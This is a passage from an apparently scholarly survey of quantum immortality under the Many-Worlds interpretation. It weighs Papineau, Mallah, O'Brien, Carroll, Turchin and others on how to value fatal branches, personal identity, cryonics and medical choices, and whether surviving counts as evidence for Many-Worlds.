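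Ćirković sides with the philosopher Paul Tappenden, who had defended the survivors' view against Papineau. He also objects that giving Hugh's death a negative utility is ad hoc. But Papineau's argument requires only that death be worse than survival, not that its utility be negative.

### How much of the agent remains

Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, thinks that people who believe their survival is certain have confused what he calls the measure of consciousness with effective probability. The measure of consciousness is an amount, proportional to branch weight. The effective probability of an outcome is a ratio, the measure of consciousness that sees the outcome divided by the total measure.

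Suppose an agent starts with a measure of 1. After an ordinary fair coin toss, the agent sees each result with a measure of 0.5, so each result has an effective probability of 0.5. After the fatal lottery, only the winner's measure of 0.5 is left, so winning has an effective probability of 0.5/0.5 = 1. The effective probability doubles because the total measure halves, and the winner gains only the prize.

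To show that the amount matters, Mallah imagines that the people in the fatal branch die over several minutes instead of instantly. He expects everyone to agree that the gamble would then be a bad idea. Once those people have died, the survivors are in exactly the same condition as if the deaths had been instant, and consciousness cannot jump to them from the dead. So the outcome is no better when the deaths are instant.

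This is a good argument that speed doesn't benefit the survivors. A survivors-only egoist could accept it and still say the slow version is worse because somebody spends several minutes dying. That person would count as a successor, and their misery would lower the average.

Mallah also argues that if the winner's branch alone contained as much consciousness as the original, an ordinary coin toss, which leaves a living observer in each branch, would double the total. Measuring a spin would add a life, as having a baby does, and people who could make measurements but didn't would be failing to create an enormous number of lives. To avoid this, someone who holds this view would have to say that consciousness in one branch grows when someone in another branch dies, although nothing that happens in one branch affects the others.

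He thinks most supporters of Many-Worlds would adopt a formula that multiplies the measure of consciousness in each branch by its quality of life and adds up the results. For the fatal lottery, this gives the same result as all-branch valuation with death at zero, because a dead agent has zero measure and so contributes nothing. Unlike zero on an ordinary utility scale, a quality of zero has a meaning in this formula, since it marks a life that is neither better nor worse than no consciousness at all.

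Mallah concedes that no utility function is correct or incorrect, but he claims that believers in certain survival have mostly misunderstood their own values. He suggests asking them whether they would rather die or relive the same moments, to find out whether they want more consciousness for its own sake. He discussed this with many such believers and concluded every time that they did want more and had not realised that the gamble would leave them with less. These conversations were informal, and he was arguing against the people whose values he was interpreting. They give some reason to doubt that many people are survivors-only egoists, but they don't show that nobody could be.

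### What Wallace and Carroll object to

In his 2012 book *The Emergent Multiverse*, Wallace draws the same comparison with a single future that Papineau does. He also argues that anyone who prefers certain life to certain death must prefer living in a high-weight branch and dying in a low-weight one to the reverse. An egoist who considers only the branches where they survive is indifferent between the two, because the weight of the survivors cancels out. Wallace admits that his objections are not decisive, because death is philosophically complicated. Deutsch, whose proof Wallace developed, describes the claim that one should ignore histories without the decision-maker as an additional assumption, and guesses that it is false.

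In Literary Hub's *If You Existed in Multiple Universes*, an excerpt from his 2019 book *Something Deeply Hidden*, Carroll appeals to how people feel about the future while they are still alive. Most people in a world with a single future would object to a sudden, painless death, even though they would not be around afterwards to regret it, because much of how they think about their lives depends on looking ahead. Carroll considers this attitude perfectly valid, and it is just as valid for someone who hopes that all their future selves will have long and happy lives.

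Carroll adds that people in different branches are separate persons. Suppose a philanthropist offers to pay a million dollars if a fair quantum coin comes up one way and asks for one dollar if it comes up the other. Carroll thinks it would be wise to accept before the measurement. But suppose the philanthropist asks for the dollar after the coin has landed on the losing side, on the grounds that another self is getting a million. The loser has no reason to be happy, because a gain in one branch does not compensate someone in another.

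The loser in this example survives and can resent the loss, whereas nobody is left to resent it in the fatal branch. Carroll's remarks about looking ahead avoid this difficulty, but they show only that an egoist is entitled to mind the fatal branch. They don't settle whether an egoist who doesn't mind it is making a mistake.

### A narrower premise

In *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, O'Brien agrees with Papineau about the garden but thinks premise (I) is too broad. On his amended version, rational agents should consider only their living successors when they assess the utility they get from personal experience. An agent who accepts this can still care about a garden or a bereaved family in every branch, including those where the agent is dead.

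O'Brien also thinks that "What should I expect?" combines two questions. An agent may be asking what will happen, or in which futures they should expect to find themselves. The first question is objective, and the ordinary branch weights give the answer, even when it concerns the agent's own survival. The second is subjective and conditional: given that the agent has successors somewhere, what should a successor expect to experience? O'Brien compares this to asking what sort of home a person could give a child if they had one. The person's income in a childless future doesn't affect the answer.

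The distinction answers Papineau's complaint that David Lewis had changed the rule about weights for no good reason, because the same weights can be used to answer both questions. But it doesn't follow that the conditional question is the right guide to action. A couple might be choosing between two jobs, one of which would make them much less likely ever to have a child. They would need to know more than what home they could give a child in each case. The fatal lottery similarly changes how much weight the survivors have, and the conditional question leaves this out.

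O'Brien says that Wallace's proof "begins too late" to settle the matter. The proof takes a set of possible rewards as given, so it doesn't establish whether an egoist should count oblivion as one of them. Wallace could add an axiom requiring agents to value every branch, but O'Brien sees drawbacks in doing so. The axiom isn't needed to derive the Born rule, and no observation supports it. It would also add a fact about value to a theory that many people like because it assumes so little beyond the quantum state.

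Wallace's axioms are already controversial. O'Brien cites an example from the philosopher Tim Maudlin, in which a student who wants to study both physics and history full-time tosses a quantum coin to decide between them. One successor then studies physics and another studies history. Few students would be satisfied with this, because each successor misses one subject. Maudlin uses the example to argue that the axioms do not properly describe someone who has preferences about other branches.

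Papineau's objection to rescaling still holds against Peter Lewis, who built the 100% into the agent's probabilities. O'Brien responds that if every outcome happens, there are no objective probabilities for the agent's confidence to match, and that the dispute is about how weights should guide decisions. This weakens Papineau's appeal to objective chance but doesn't independently support the 100%. An egoist who follows O'Brien doesn't need that support, because they now use the survivors' average to represent what they value rather than how confident they are.

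O'Brien also answers the comparison with a single future by pointing out that death there would end the agent's mental life, while in the branching world a successor always continues it. This difference is real, but it is not enough to justify survivors-only valuation. The egoist must also hold that, once there is a successor, it makes no difference whether that successor has a weight of a half or a billionth. Mallah argues against this further claim, and nothing in O'Brien's reply to Wallace makes it more attractive.

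One might try to settle the dispute by asking which agents achieve their goals. Survivors-only egoists would risk death for trivial gains, so they seem to do badly. O'Brien replies that this test assumes they want to survive in as much of the future as possible, when they want only to survive somewhere. His reply is fair, but it doesn't help with the preference reversal described earlier, where the egoist does badly by their own standards.

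### Living with constant vacuum decay

O'Brien accepts that there may be no fact about which valuation is rational, but he tells a story to show that the survivors' attitude would still be easier to live with. In the story, engineers discover a cheap, clean form of nuclear fusion twenty years from now. Twenty years later, it supplies almost all of humanity's energy, and after another twenty, physicists have a complete fundamental theory that passes every test. The reactors have been running for more than twenty years, but according to this theory they should be causing vacuum decay so often that everyone can expect to die within five minutes.

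Scientists eventually conclude that Many-Worlds is true and that the reactors are constantly destroying the world in nearly all branches. If half of the remaining weight survived each five-minute period, for example, the survivors would have about 2 × 10⁻⁸⁷ of the original weight after one day.

People who count the fatal branches are terrified at first and want to stop the reactors. An immediate shutdown would cause famine and war, but a slow one makes little sense if almost everything ends every hour. While they argue, nothing happens, and the fear wears off. Some of them decide that they will always survive. Others still think they should expect to die but no longer worry about it. Children grow up with the idea, and eventually only a fringe is still worried.

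The story removes several distractions from the original thought experiment. Nobody has to grieve, and nobody doubts Many-Worlds. The danger is continuous, so there is no single gamble to refuse, and death is immediate. O'Brien argues that Carroll's attitude would not last long in these conditions. He thinks that if no fact settles which attitude is rational, people's ability to keep up an attitude counts in its favour.

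But people would probably calm down in a world with a single future too, if they had been lucky for twenty years. O'Brien says that humans naturally expect the future to resemble the past. Their calm would then come from habit, whatever they thought about fatal branches. He acknowledges that his characters might have normalcy bias, the tendency to underestimate a danger because life has been normal so far, but he prefers to see their behaviour as revealing what they care about. It is hard to tell what they care about from their behaviour, because a shutdown would require a large sacrifice, and someone who thought the fatal branches were terrible might still put up with the reactors.

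Carroll's view also does not require permanent terror, since a person can think an outcome is very bad without fearing it every day. The people in the story who expect to die but have stopped worrying show that all-branch valuation can be psychologically stable too.

### Who dies in the fatal branch

Theories of identity disagree about whether anyone alive before the lottery will die in it. David Lewis's theory implies that someone will. He held that when a person divides, there were two people all along who shared the earlier part of their lives, much as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. Tappenden explains that in a branching world, the agent's present stage (the agent at this moment) is part of many persons, one for every later branch.

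In the fatal lottery, one of these persons is about to die. If the agent can wonder which person they are, they should be 50% confident that they are that one. In effect, they have a single future but do not know which. O'Brien accepts that Papineau's argument about probability would work on this view. Lewis's theory of identity therefore fits badly with his advice never to expect death.

But the agent may not be able to wonder this. If two persons share a stage, they also share its thoughts, so a single thought of "Which one am I?" belongs to both. Tappenden disputes the use of shared stages to explain uncertainty before branching. Alastair Wilson, who wrote *The Quantum Doomsday Argument*, prefers to think of worlds as diverging. They match until some moment but have no parts in common, so each contains its own person, who can be ignorant of which world they are in.

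O'Brien objects that something would have to distinguish people who are exactly alike before the measurement. Philosophers call such a bare identity a haecceity, and no experiment could detect one. Carroll says that what matters to being a person is psychological continuity, not "some mystical essence".

The philosopher Theodore Sider defends a different account, the stage view. On this account, the word "I" refers only to the present stage, and "I will see up" is true if that stage has the right relation to a later one that sees up. Before an ordinary coin toss, the agent can truly say both "I will see up" and "I will see down". Before the fatal lottery, the agent has a later stage only in the winning branch. Since there is no hidden fact about which future belongs to the agent, the agent has no uncertainty about it that could justify a 50% expectation of death. An all-branch egoist who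 accepts the stage view has to base their objection to the lottery on its effect on the future as a whole.

Parfit's view that continuity is what matters has much the same effect. In his brain-division case, if only one half of the brain survived the operation, the patient's mental life would continue. O'Brien uses Parfit to argue that the lottery doesn't end the agent's mental life either, and that the agent merely fails to divide.

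The analogy helps the survivors-only egoist, but the patient with one surviving half has a whole life ahead of them, and it is less clear that one successor in a branch of weight 0.5 should count for as much as two successors in branches of that weight. Mallah also denies that there are any deep facts about identity, and Carroll cites Parfit with approval, yet both reject the gamble. Parfit's view removes one reason for refusing, the thought that "I" might turn out to be the one who dies, but it doesn't give the egoist a reason to accept.

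*Why We Shouldn't Pity Schrödinger's Kitty* (2019) combines Lewis's idea that persons are made up of stages with Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory, which holds that a later person is identical to an earlier one only if they continue that person's life more closely than anyone else does. Taken alone, Nozick's theory has the odd consequence that whether a successor is the original agent can depend on a death in another branch, even though the successor's own life is the same either way. After an ordinary fair coin toss, the two successors would be equally close, so neither would be the original agent. After the fatal lottery, the winner would have no rival and would therefore be the agent.

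Any delay before death makes the survivors-only position harder to defend, whichever theory of identity is right. In *Many Worlds, the Born Rule, and Self-Locating Uncertainty*, Carroll and Sebens consider an observer who has not yet seen the result after the branches separate. This observer can know the entire quantum state without knowing which branch they are on. Carroll and Sebens argue that the observer's confidence in being on each branch should match that branch's weight. If so, a successor in a fair fatal lottery who hasn't seen the result should be 50% confident of being on the branch where they will die.

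O'Brien chose vacuum decay to eliminate this interval, but whether it does depends on how branching works. Suppose a bubble that formed five billion light years away is about to reach the Earth. If branching happens everywhere at once, the people here are already on a doomed branch and don't know it. If branching spreads no faster than light, they have not yet branched. O'Brien assumes the second, but notes that Carroll thinks there is no fact about which is correct. If Carroll is right, there may also be no fact about whether a survivors-only egoist has a doomed successor to count.

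## Which risks leave a living successor

If vacuum decay is possible and Many-Worlds is true, bubbles form at different times in different branches, so an egoist who dies in one bubble still has successors in branches where that bubble never formed. But whether space is stable at all depends on laws of nature that are the same in every branch.

Suppose a machine will trigger vacuum decay if a new theory of physics is true and do nothing if it is false. An egoist who thinks the theory is 50% likely to be true faces the same odds of death as in the fatal lottery. But if the theory is true, the egoist dies in every branch. The lottery is a branching risk, meaning that some branches are certain to contain a survivor. The danger from the machine comes from a common uncertainty, or uncertainty about a fact that is the same in every branch.

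### Two ways to rescale

The usual reason for ignoring fatal branches is that the agent has a successor in another branch. This gives a survivors-only egoist no reason to ignore the possibility that they have no successor anywhere. They should therefore rescale within each hypothesis, by working out the survivors' average on the assumption that it is true. They can then average the results by probability:

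V(within) = Σ P(H) · V(survivors|H)

Here P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis H. If H leaves no survivors, the survivors' average is 0/0, so the egoist needs a separate utility for dying in every branch. Suppose that utility is 0, the egoist's current life has a utility of 100, and turning on the machine earns a prize worth 10. Turning it on is then worth 0.5 × 110 + 0.5 × 0 = 55, which is less than 100, so the egoist refuses.

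The alternative is to pool the survivors from all the hypotheses and rescale once:

V(pooled) = Σ P(H) · S(H) · V(survivors|H) / Σ P(H) · S(H)

S(H) is the total weight of the branches with a living successor if H is true. If H leaves no living successor, S(H) is zero and H adds nothing to either sum. For the machine, the result is (0.5 × 110) / 0.5 = 110, so an egoist who pools turns it on.

Pooling gives the same answer in a world with a single future, where it also leaves out every possibility in which the agent dies. O'Brien's defence in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* is that a successor always continues the agent's mental life. An egoist who pools therefore cannot use this defence, because they ignore their death even when no successor continues their mental life.

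Whether Many-Worlds is true is a common uncertainty. Suppose an egoist who rescales within each hypothesis gives the theory a probability of c. The fair fatal lottery is worth 110 to them if Many-Worlds is true and 55 if there is only one future. Its expected value is therefore 55 + 55c, which exceeds the 100 they get by refusing only if c is above about 0.82. Even a convinced survivors-only egoist should therefore refuse the lottery unless they are very confident that Many-Worlds is true.

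Ordinary random devices can be hard to classify. Tegmark says the thought experiment needs a quantum random event, not a deterministic one. Bruce (2004), in *Schrödinger's Rabbits*, quotes this condition but doubts it excludes much. A tiny difference in the position of an electron on the other side of the world would soon change how the balls fall in a lottery machine, so different branches probably get different winning numbers. But if the draw has already happened, its result is fixed for the agent and all their successors, even if they don't know it yet. People in branches that separated before the draw may see different results, but they are not the agent's successors.

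### Guessing a digit of π

The economist James Miller suggested a case that combines the two kinds of uncertainty, and he and Turchin describe it in *Quantum Immortality*. An agent guesses the tenth digit of π, without having looked it up, and goes to sleep. Seven quantum coins are tossed during the night. The agent wakes if the guess is right, if all seven coins land heads, or both, and otherwise dies in their sleep.

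The guess has a 0.1 chance of being right, in which case the agent has a successor in every branch. If it is wrong, the agent has successors only in the branches where all seven coins land heads, which have a weight of 1/128. Someone who believes in quantum immortality is therefore certain to wake, and can ask why they should expect this.

Pooling the survivors gives the probability that the guess was right as

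(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/128) ≈ 0.93

Rescaling within each hypothesis leaves the probability that the guess is right at 0.1. There is a 90% chance that it is wrong, in which case all the agent's successors are alive because of the coins.

If waking also brings a prize worth 10, the valuations compare as follows. Declining is worth 100 in every case.

| Gamble | All-branch | Within each hypothesis | Pooled |
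|---|---|---|---|
| One fair quantum coin | 55 | 110 | 110 |
| The digit of π alone | 11 | 11 | 110 |
| The digit of π or seven coins | 11.8 | 110 | 110 |

Adding the coins raises the value of the π gamble from 11 to 110 for an egoist who rescales within each hypothesis. A billion coins would have the same effect as seven, because this egoist needs only a successor in some branch, whichever digit is correct. The all-branch egoist values the coins at less than one unit, because they add so little surviving weight.

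Miller and Turchin find it absurd for the agent to be confident in the guess before going to sleep. With ten coins instead of seven, pooling would make the agent 99% confident, even though tossing more coins cannot improve anyone's knowledge of π. An evidential agent has no reason to accept that figure, because entering the gamble is not evidence about the digit. Using that figure before waking is another case of what Papineau calls premature renormalisation.

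The difference affects how the agent should bet. Suppose a bookmaker offers a ticket that pays $100 if the guess was right, and the bookmaker collects the price from whoever wakes. The agent should pay up to $93 if they pool and up to $10 if they rescale within each hypothesis.

One reader of Miller and Turchin's article argues that repeated trials would confirm the higher figure. Suppose 1,280 agents go through the experiment, each with their own digit to guess. On average, 128 of them guess correctly and survive in every branch. The other 1,152 survive with a weight of 1/128 each, for a total of 9. So 128/137 of the surviving weight, or about 93%, belongs to people who guessed correctly. The reader is right about this total, but nine in ten of the agents have no successor who guessed correctly, and an egoist has no reason to count other people's successors when choosing a bet for their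 own.

Rescaling within each hypothesis can also lose the agent's successors money. Suppose that on waking, the successor revises the probability to 93%, as ordinary updating on survival would suggest. Before going to sleep, the agent would gladly sell the $100 ticket for $20. The successor would gladly buy it back for $90. Every successor ends up $70 poorer, whatever the digit is.

Miller and Turchin connect each figure with a different view of identity. If identity depends on a person's path, the agent should follow each possible history forward from the present. Nine times in ten, this leads to a wrong guess and a lucky set of coins. If identity depends only on a person's state, the agent should think of themselves as chosen at random from all the survivors, most of whom guessed correctly.

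Turchin worries that path-dependent identity makes probabilities depend on something no outsider can observe. If a machine makes copies of someone one after another, each from the last, the final copy may have a much smaller chance of being "me" than if the machine had made them all at once, although the resulting people are the same. A reader replies that it isn't mysterious for a probability to depend on how something was selected. If a coin toss decides whether to draw from a bag containing one red ball or a bag containing 1,000 blue ones, the chance of drawing red is one half, even though only one ball in 1,001 is red. Turchin accepts that this is a serious objection.

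How the agent chooses the digit also matters. If a quantum device picks it, a tenth of the branches by weight contain a correct guess, whatever the tenth digit of π is. The risk is now a branching risk, and both methods of rescaling give 0.93 before the device operates. After the device picks a digit, an agent who rescales within each hypothesis goes back to 0.1. This resembles the earlier preference reversal, because the agent stops counting the people in other branches as successors.

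### Surviving an AI catastrophe

Miller and Turchin apply the example to people who expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Such a person might think there is a 10% chance that they are wrong about the danger and, if they are right, a 1/128 chance that humanity survives by luck. AI's inherent danger would be a common uncertainty, while luck varies between branches. By the same arithmetic as before, the person should expect to survive because AI was never so dangerous if they pool the survivors, but by luck if they rescale within each hypothesis.

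According to Miller and Turchin, this could affect what such people do now. Someone who cares about their future reputation might publicly support the pessimists only if survivors would probably remember them as wise, which is more likely if survival was obviously a matter of luck. Investors can enjoy long-term returns only in futures where they survive. If the pessimists are right about how powerful AI will become, a company with large AI investments, such as Microsoft, would do especially well in the branches where people survive by luck.

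They also consider a "future anthropic shadow", in which people already observe events that will help them survive later. Their example is a rising risk of war over Taiwan, which could disrupt the supply of computer chips and slow AI development. A believer in quantum immortality might expect such a war because it makes their survival more likely.

This doesn't follow from survivors-only valuation, because the agent has living successors tomorrow whether or not the war begins. Suppose 10% of tomorrow's successors by weight will see the war, and that the war would prevent a later catastrophe that otherwise leaves only 1% of the weight alive. Among those still alive after the catastrophe, the share who remember the war is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.009), or about 92%. Only someone who averages over this later group in advance should expect to see a war tomorrow. Turchin acknowledges that he has not shown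 how future survival could affect what people observe now. He suggests that it might if people should think of themselves as random members of a set of whole lives, not of moments.

Another reader compares belief in quantum immortality to hearing from a reliable genie that one will live forever. That news would be a good reason to expect events that make a long life more likely, including a war that slows AI. But the genie's promise rules out the histories in which the listener dies, whereas under Many-Worlds those histories still happen, even if some branch always contains a successor.

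One person's survival is also weak evidence that humanity will survive. Turchin pointed out in 2018 that quantum immortality might make someone the only survivor of a global catastrophe. An egoist who expects to survive an AI catastrophe therefore needs a further reason to expect that anyone else will survive, or that there will still be a stock market.

In the published version of the argument, Turchin and Miller (2025) conclude that anyone who combines quantum immortality with this pessimism about AI must reject simple Bayesian reasoning or go beyond it. But Bayes' rule doesn't seem to be the problem. It gives 93% for someone who has woken up and 10% for someone who hasn't yet gone to sleep.

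### Injured survivors

A wrong guess with no coins to help would still leave the agent some successors. Almost any physical process can fail through quantum effects, so the agent would survive in branches of tiny weight. The egoist could not assume a utility of 0 for this outcome, and would have to consider what condition those survivors were in.

Tegmark's thought experiment requires that the random event be quantum, that death come before the agent can become aware of the result, and that the lethal outcome be virtually certain to kill the agent, not just injure them. He points out that most accidents and common causes of death do not satisfy all three conditions.

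The requirement of near certainty matters because survivors-only valuation counts an injured survivor in full. Return to the fair fatal lottery, and suppose that a fifth of the losing branch by weight contains a badly injured survivor whose life has a utility of 20. The lottery is then worth

V(survivors) = (0.5 × 110 + 0.1 × 20) / (0.5 + 0.1) = 95

The survivors-only egoist now prefers to decline, but would be indifferent if an eighth of the losing branch survived injured. The all-branch valuation rises from 55 to 57 because surviving injured is worth 20, while death is worth 0.

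The odds of winning, which cancelled out before, now matter a lot. If the winning branch has a weight of 0.01, and 1% of the losing branch survives injured, the injured survivors have about the same total weight as the winners. The average across all survivors is then about 65. If the odds of winning are one in a million, the average falls to about 20, hardly better than certain injury.

Bruce makes a similar calculation for a lottery with a 1 in 100 million chance of winning. If 1% of losers are injured instead of killed, a survivor is a million times more likely to be poor and injured than rich and unharmed. For winners to outnumber injured losers by a hundred to one, a loser's chance of being injured instead of killed would have to be below 1 in 10 billion. Bruce doubts that any comparable machine has ever been so reliable. Survivors-only valuation therefore does not support such a gamble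 in any realistic case.

### Lewis's fear of endless decline

David Lewis realised that people would face this problem even if they never gambled. Bruce illustrates his reasoning with a pedestrian who steps in front of a truck. In some branches, a single extra photon reaches the pedestrian's eye and alerts them in time. In others, the truck hits them, but an extraordinary coincidence in the motion of molecules keeps them alive. Branches where the coincidence is just large enough to leave them alive but badly injured have far more weight than branches where it leaves them unharmed.

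Lewis thought that if there is no collapse, people should mostly expect "cumulative deterioration that stops just short of death". He compared them to the Struldbruggs in *Gulliver's Travels*, who grow old and infirm but cannot die. An egoist who accepted his rule could not avoid this by declining risky bets, because illness, accidents and old age also kill people in some branches and leave injured survivors in others.

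Bruce reports several replies from supporters of Many-Worlds. Deutsch said at a seminar that he was not afraid, because in most branches where he lived for a very long time, medicine would have advanced and he would be reasonably healthy. This is reassuring about old age, but Bruce points out that it is less help to someone who has just been hit by a truck. Better medicine may account for only some of the ways that person could survive.

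Tegmark replied that consciousness fades gradually. He cannot experience a branch in which he is completely absent, but he can experience one in which his thoughts slow down and his memory fails. Wallace similarly argued that consciousness doesn't depend on a single point in the brain that either survives or doesn't, so it can dwindle to practically nothing as more of the brain stops working.

If they are right, survivors-only valuation needs a rule for when a fading person stops counting as a successor. Suppose half of the branches by weight contain someone barely conscious whose life has a utility close to 0. The fair lottery is then worth about 55 if that person counts as a successor and 110 if not. An all-branch egoist values the lottery at about 55 either way, so doesn't need to decide exactly when a person has died.

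In *Should we fear quantum torment?*, Aranyosi (2012) accepts that people should expect to survive but denies that they should expect to suffer forever. He argues that survival in the relevant sense requires consciousness, not just life, so the branching that matters happens before a person loses consciousness, not just before they die. Someone crossing a road should mostly expect to avoid a serious accident, because the branches where they avoid one have more weight than the branches where they barely survive a collision.

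He also argues that severe brain damage limits how much a person can suffer, and that patients who emerge from a coma usually have amnesia. In the long run, people might have only extremely brief moments of awareness, with no memory of any earlier suffering. *Why We Shouldn't Pity Schrödinger's Kitty* is similarly hopeful, concluding from its theory of identity that most people's futures do not include endless misery.

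Turchin is not fully convinced, because cancer, paralysis and depression can cause great distress without making anyone unconscious. Aranyosi's argument is strongest for sudden accidents that a person can avoid completely. It is less reassuring for someone who is already ill, because their healthy counterparts separated from them before the illness began and are no longer among their successors.

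Turchin thinks that strange kinds of survival would eventually become the most common, once the ordinary ways of staying alive were unlikely enough. Most of the remaining survivors might be people whom aliens had rescued or a superintelligent AI had reconstructed, and some might find that they had been living in a simulation. Their lives could be wonderful or terrible, and it is hard to see how an egoist could estimate how good those lives would be on average.

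### Forgetting and merging

Turchin also answers the objection that survivors have less and less weight by arguing from the way a dying mind becomes simpler. He imagines two women called Alice whose memories differ only in the colour of their first cup. If both forget the colour, their minds become identical, and he treats them as one person with twice the weight. If one of them then dies, the weight only returns to its original level. Forgetting one bit doubles the weight, so forgetting 1,000 bits would multiply it by about 10³⁰⁰, enough to offset 1,000 gambles with even odds of survival.

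Turchin thinks it would be absurd to lose memories on purpose to gain weight, and he uses the example to argue against multiplying utility by weight. But the absurdity seems to come from how he counts. If each Alice has a weight of 1, their combined weight is 2 both before and after they forget the colour, and it falls to 1 when one dies. Forgetting appears to help only if an Alice leaves out the other's weight before forgetting and counts it as her own afterwards.

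He is also unsure whether the argument applies to Many-Worlds. It seems to him to work for copies in distant regions of a very large universe, but he thinks it may not work for merging quantum branches. A survivors-only egoist doesn't need the argument anyway, because the total surviving weight cancels out of their calculation.

### Cryonics and medical choices

Turchin draws practical conclusions from what he calls multiverse immortality, which also includes survival through distant copies. He considers a cancer patient who must choose between risky surgery and a long course of chemotherapy. If the surgery can only kill or cure, he argues, a patient who believes in multiverse immortality should choose it because they will experience only the cure. Chemotherapy might leave them alive in very poor condition.

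This conclusion depends on survivors-only valuation. Suppose surgery gives the patient a cure worth 100 in branches with a total weight of 0.6 and kills them in the rest, while chemotherapy gives them a life worth 80 in every branch. The survivors' average favours surgery by 100 to 80, but all-branch valuation favours chemotherapy by 80 to 60. The conclusion also depends on surgery having only two results. If surgery cured the patient at a weight of 0.4 and left them with a life worth 20 at a weight of 0.2, the survivors' average would be about 73, and even a survivors-only egoist should choose chemotherapy.

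Turchin's other main example is cryonics, the preservation of a person's body or brain at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Suppose cryonics has a 0.1% chance of working, and a person's chance of living until 2100 without it is one in a million. Cryonics then accounts for about 99.9% of their chance of being alive in 2100. Because Turchin puts the probability of multiverse immortality at 50%, he concludes that signing up gives a person a 50% subjective chance of revival, 500 times the original figure.

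The calculation does not account for why cryonics might fail. If the technology works in some branches and not in others, survivors-only reasoning supports his figure. But biological facts that are the same in every branch may determine whether current methods preserve enough of the brain for revival. If all the uncertainty is about such facts, rescaling within each hypothesis gives a 99.9% chance that cryonics works in no branch, in which case the few successors alive in 2100 have survived some other way. The chance of revival remains 0.1%, even for someone certain of quantum immortality.

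The uncertainty is probably a mixture. For example, there might be a 1% chance that preservation works and, if it does, a 10% weight of branches in which somebody revives the patient. The overall chance is again 0.1%. A person certain of quantum immortality could raise it to about 1% by ignoring the branches where revival was possible but never happened. To get close to Turchin's figure from these numbers, they would have to pool the survivors, and so treat their own future survival as evidence about biology.

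Turchin says that people who want their friends to survive too must still try to improve the technology, because the rescaling helps only the person who does it. Some of his advice doesn't require rescaling. An all-branch egoist could also sign up for cryonics if it were cheap enough, because even a 0.1% chance of a long life has some value. He also notes that trying to live long enough to benefit from better medicine makes sense even if quantum immortality is false.

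In the discussion of his later article with Miller, Turchin says that quantum immortality matters to egoists who follow evidential decision theory but not to agents who follow causal or updateless decision theory. The medical examples support the contrast with causal decision theory no better than the fatal lottery did, because choosing surgery or cryonics is not evidence of anything that would change its chance of success.

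## What a survivor may infer and how they should bet

Someone who has survived a fatal lottery knows they are alive, so taking their survival into account is no longer premature. Their survival may be evidence about whether Many-Worlds is true, and it may affect how they should bet on anything that changed their chance of surviving.

### Whether survival is evidence for Many-Worlds

Under Bayes' rule, evidence supports whichever theory made it more likely, and the ratio of the two likelihoods gives the strength of the support. Tegmark's figure of 99.9% for a survivor of ten fair rounds follows if the agent started at even odds and survival had a likelihood of 1/1,024 under collapse and 1 under Many-Worlds. A sceptic who started by giving Many-Worlds a probability of one in a thousand would end up at about a half.

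Papineau disputes the likelihood of 1. He treats survival like any other quantum result, such as measuring an atom's spin as up, which is no evidence for Many-Worlds either.

If a survivor could infer Many-Worlds just because it guaranteed that somebody would see the result, the same inference would work for harmless experiments. Ten tosses of a quantum coin always produce some sequence of ups and downs. Under collapse, the exact sequence observed had a probability of 1/1,024, whereas under Many-Worlds somebody was certain to see it. By that reasoning, anyone who recorded ten tosses could be 99.9% confident of Many-Worlds. Tegmark thinks ordinary experiments cannot distinguish the theories, so he needs a reason to treat fatal ones differently.

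Mallah agrees with Papineau but argues by counting people. Suppose 200 people out of 10 billion enter a lottery that gives each of them a 50% chance of dying. If there is only one world, about 100 of them survive. Under Many-Worlds, exactly half of their total measure survives. The effective probability of being a survivor is about 100 in 10 billion in both cases, so a survivor learns nothing from surviving about which theory is true.

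Mallah allows one exception. If only one observer had ever existed, and that observer survived many rounds and then lived for a long time, their survival would support Many-Worlds, because with a single future they would probably have died, leaving no observers. Even this observer would have no reason to play again, since another round would still halve their measure.

The dispute also affects how an agent should plan to bet. Before the ten rounds, an agent might arrange a bet on Many-Worlds that takes effect only if they survive. An all-branch egoist reasons that if Many-Worlds is true, successors with a weight of 1/1,024 will collect the winnings, and if it is false, they have a 1/1,024 chance of surviving to pay. The two fractions cancel, so this egoist should accept the same odds as they would without the lottery. A survivors-only egoist who rescales within each hypothesis counts the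 winnings in full but still gives the loss only a 1/1,024 chance. They should therefore accept odds of up to 1,024:1, which correspond to Tegmark's 99.9%. His figure is right for planning such a bet if survivors-only valuation is right, but it provides no independent reason to adopt that valuation.

### The parallel with fine-tuning

In *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, O'Brien argues that Papineau's position commits him to more than it seems to. Physicists have found that the universe would apparently have had no life if some constants of nature had been slightly different. One proposed explanation is that very many universes exist, with different constants. Some permit life, and observers can only find themselves in one of those.

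Roger White objected in 2000 that the many-universe explanation of fine-tuning explains why some universe permits life, but not why this one does. Papineau's objection has the same form, with "I survived" in place of "this universe permits life". O'Brien concludes that either both objections succeed or both fail. This is awkward for critics of quantum immortality, because Wallace, Carroll and Papineau have all indicated that they find the many-universe explanation viable. Wallace avoids the problem by making a weaker claim than Papineau, namely that quantum immortality has no bearing on the evidence for Many-Worlds because the experiment remains a thought experiment.

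The two cases seem to differ because the agent in the lottery exists beforehand, whereas nobody existed before the constants took their values. Papineau could therefore treat the agent's existence as background knowledge and ask how likely this person was to survive. O'Brien replies that this assumes a fact about who the survivor is beyond their memories and character. On the stage view, "I" can refer only to the survivor once the lottery is over, so "I am the survivor" is trivially true. "I am the one who saw up" is informative because somebody in another branch saw down.

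O'Brien also considers an ordinary disaster that kills 99% of the people caught in it. A survivor can be surprised to be among the lucky 1%, because there were other people who died. On the stage view, there is no such group of potential victims before a quantum measurement. There is one on David Lewis's view, which allows several persons to share a stage, so O'Brien thinks Papineau needs something like it.

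But Mallah reaches Papineau's conclusion without these commitments. He denies that there are deep facts about identity, and he accepts fine-tuning as evidence for many universes. He distinguishes fine-tuning from the lottery by the number of observers. A single universe would probably have had none, while a lottery with 200 entrants leaves billions of observers whichever theory is true.

Baxter (2026), in *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?*, makes a similar argument from the existence of life. If histories that contain life are rare enough, life would be surprising if there were only one history, but almost certain to exist somewhere if there were many. Baxter considers Many-Worlds a natural candidate for supplying many histories. The argument is close to Mallah's exception, since a single history without life would have no observers.

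Mallah reasons as though the survivor were a random member of the whole population of observers. There is a larger debate about whether people should reason about themselves this way, and it often centres on a puzzle called Sleeping Beauty.

### Sleeping Beauty

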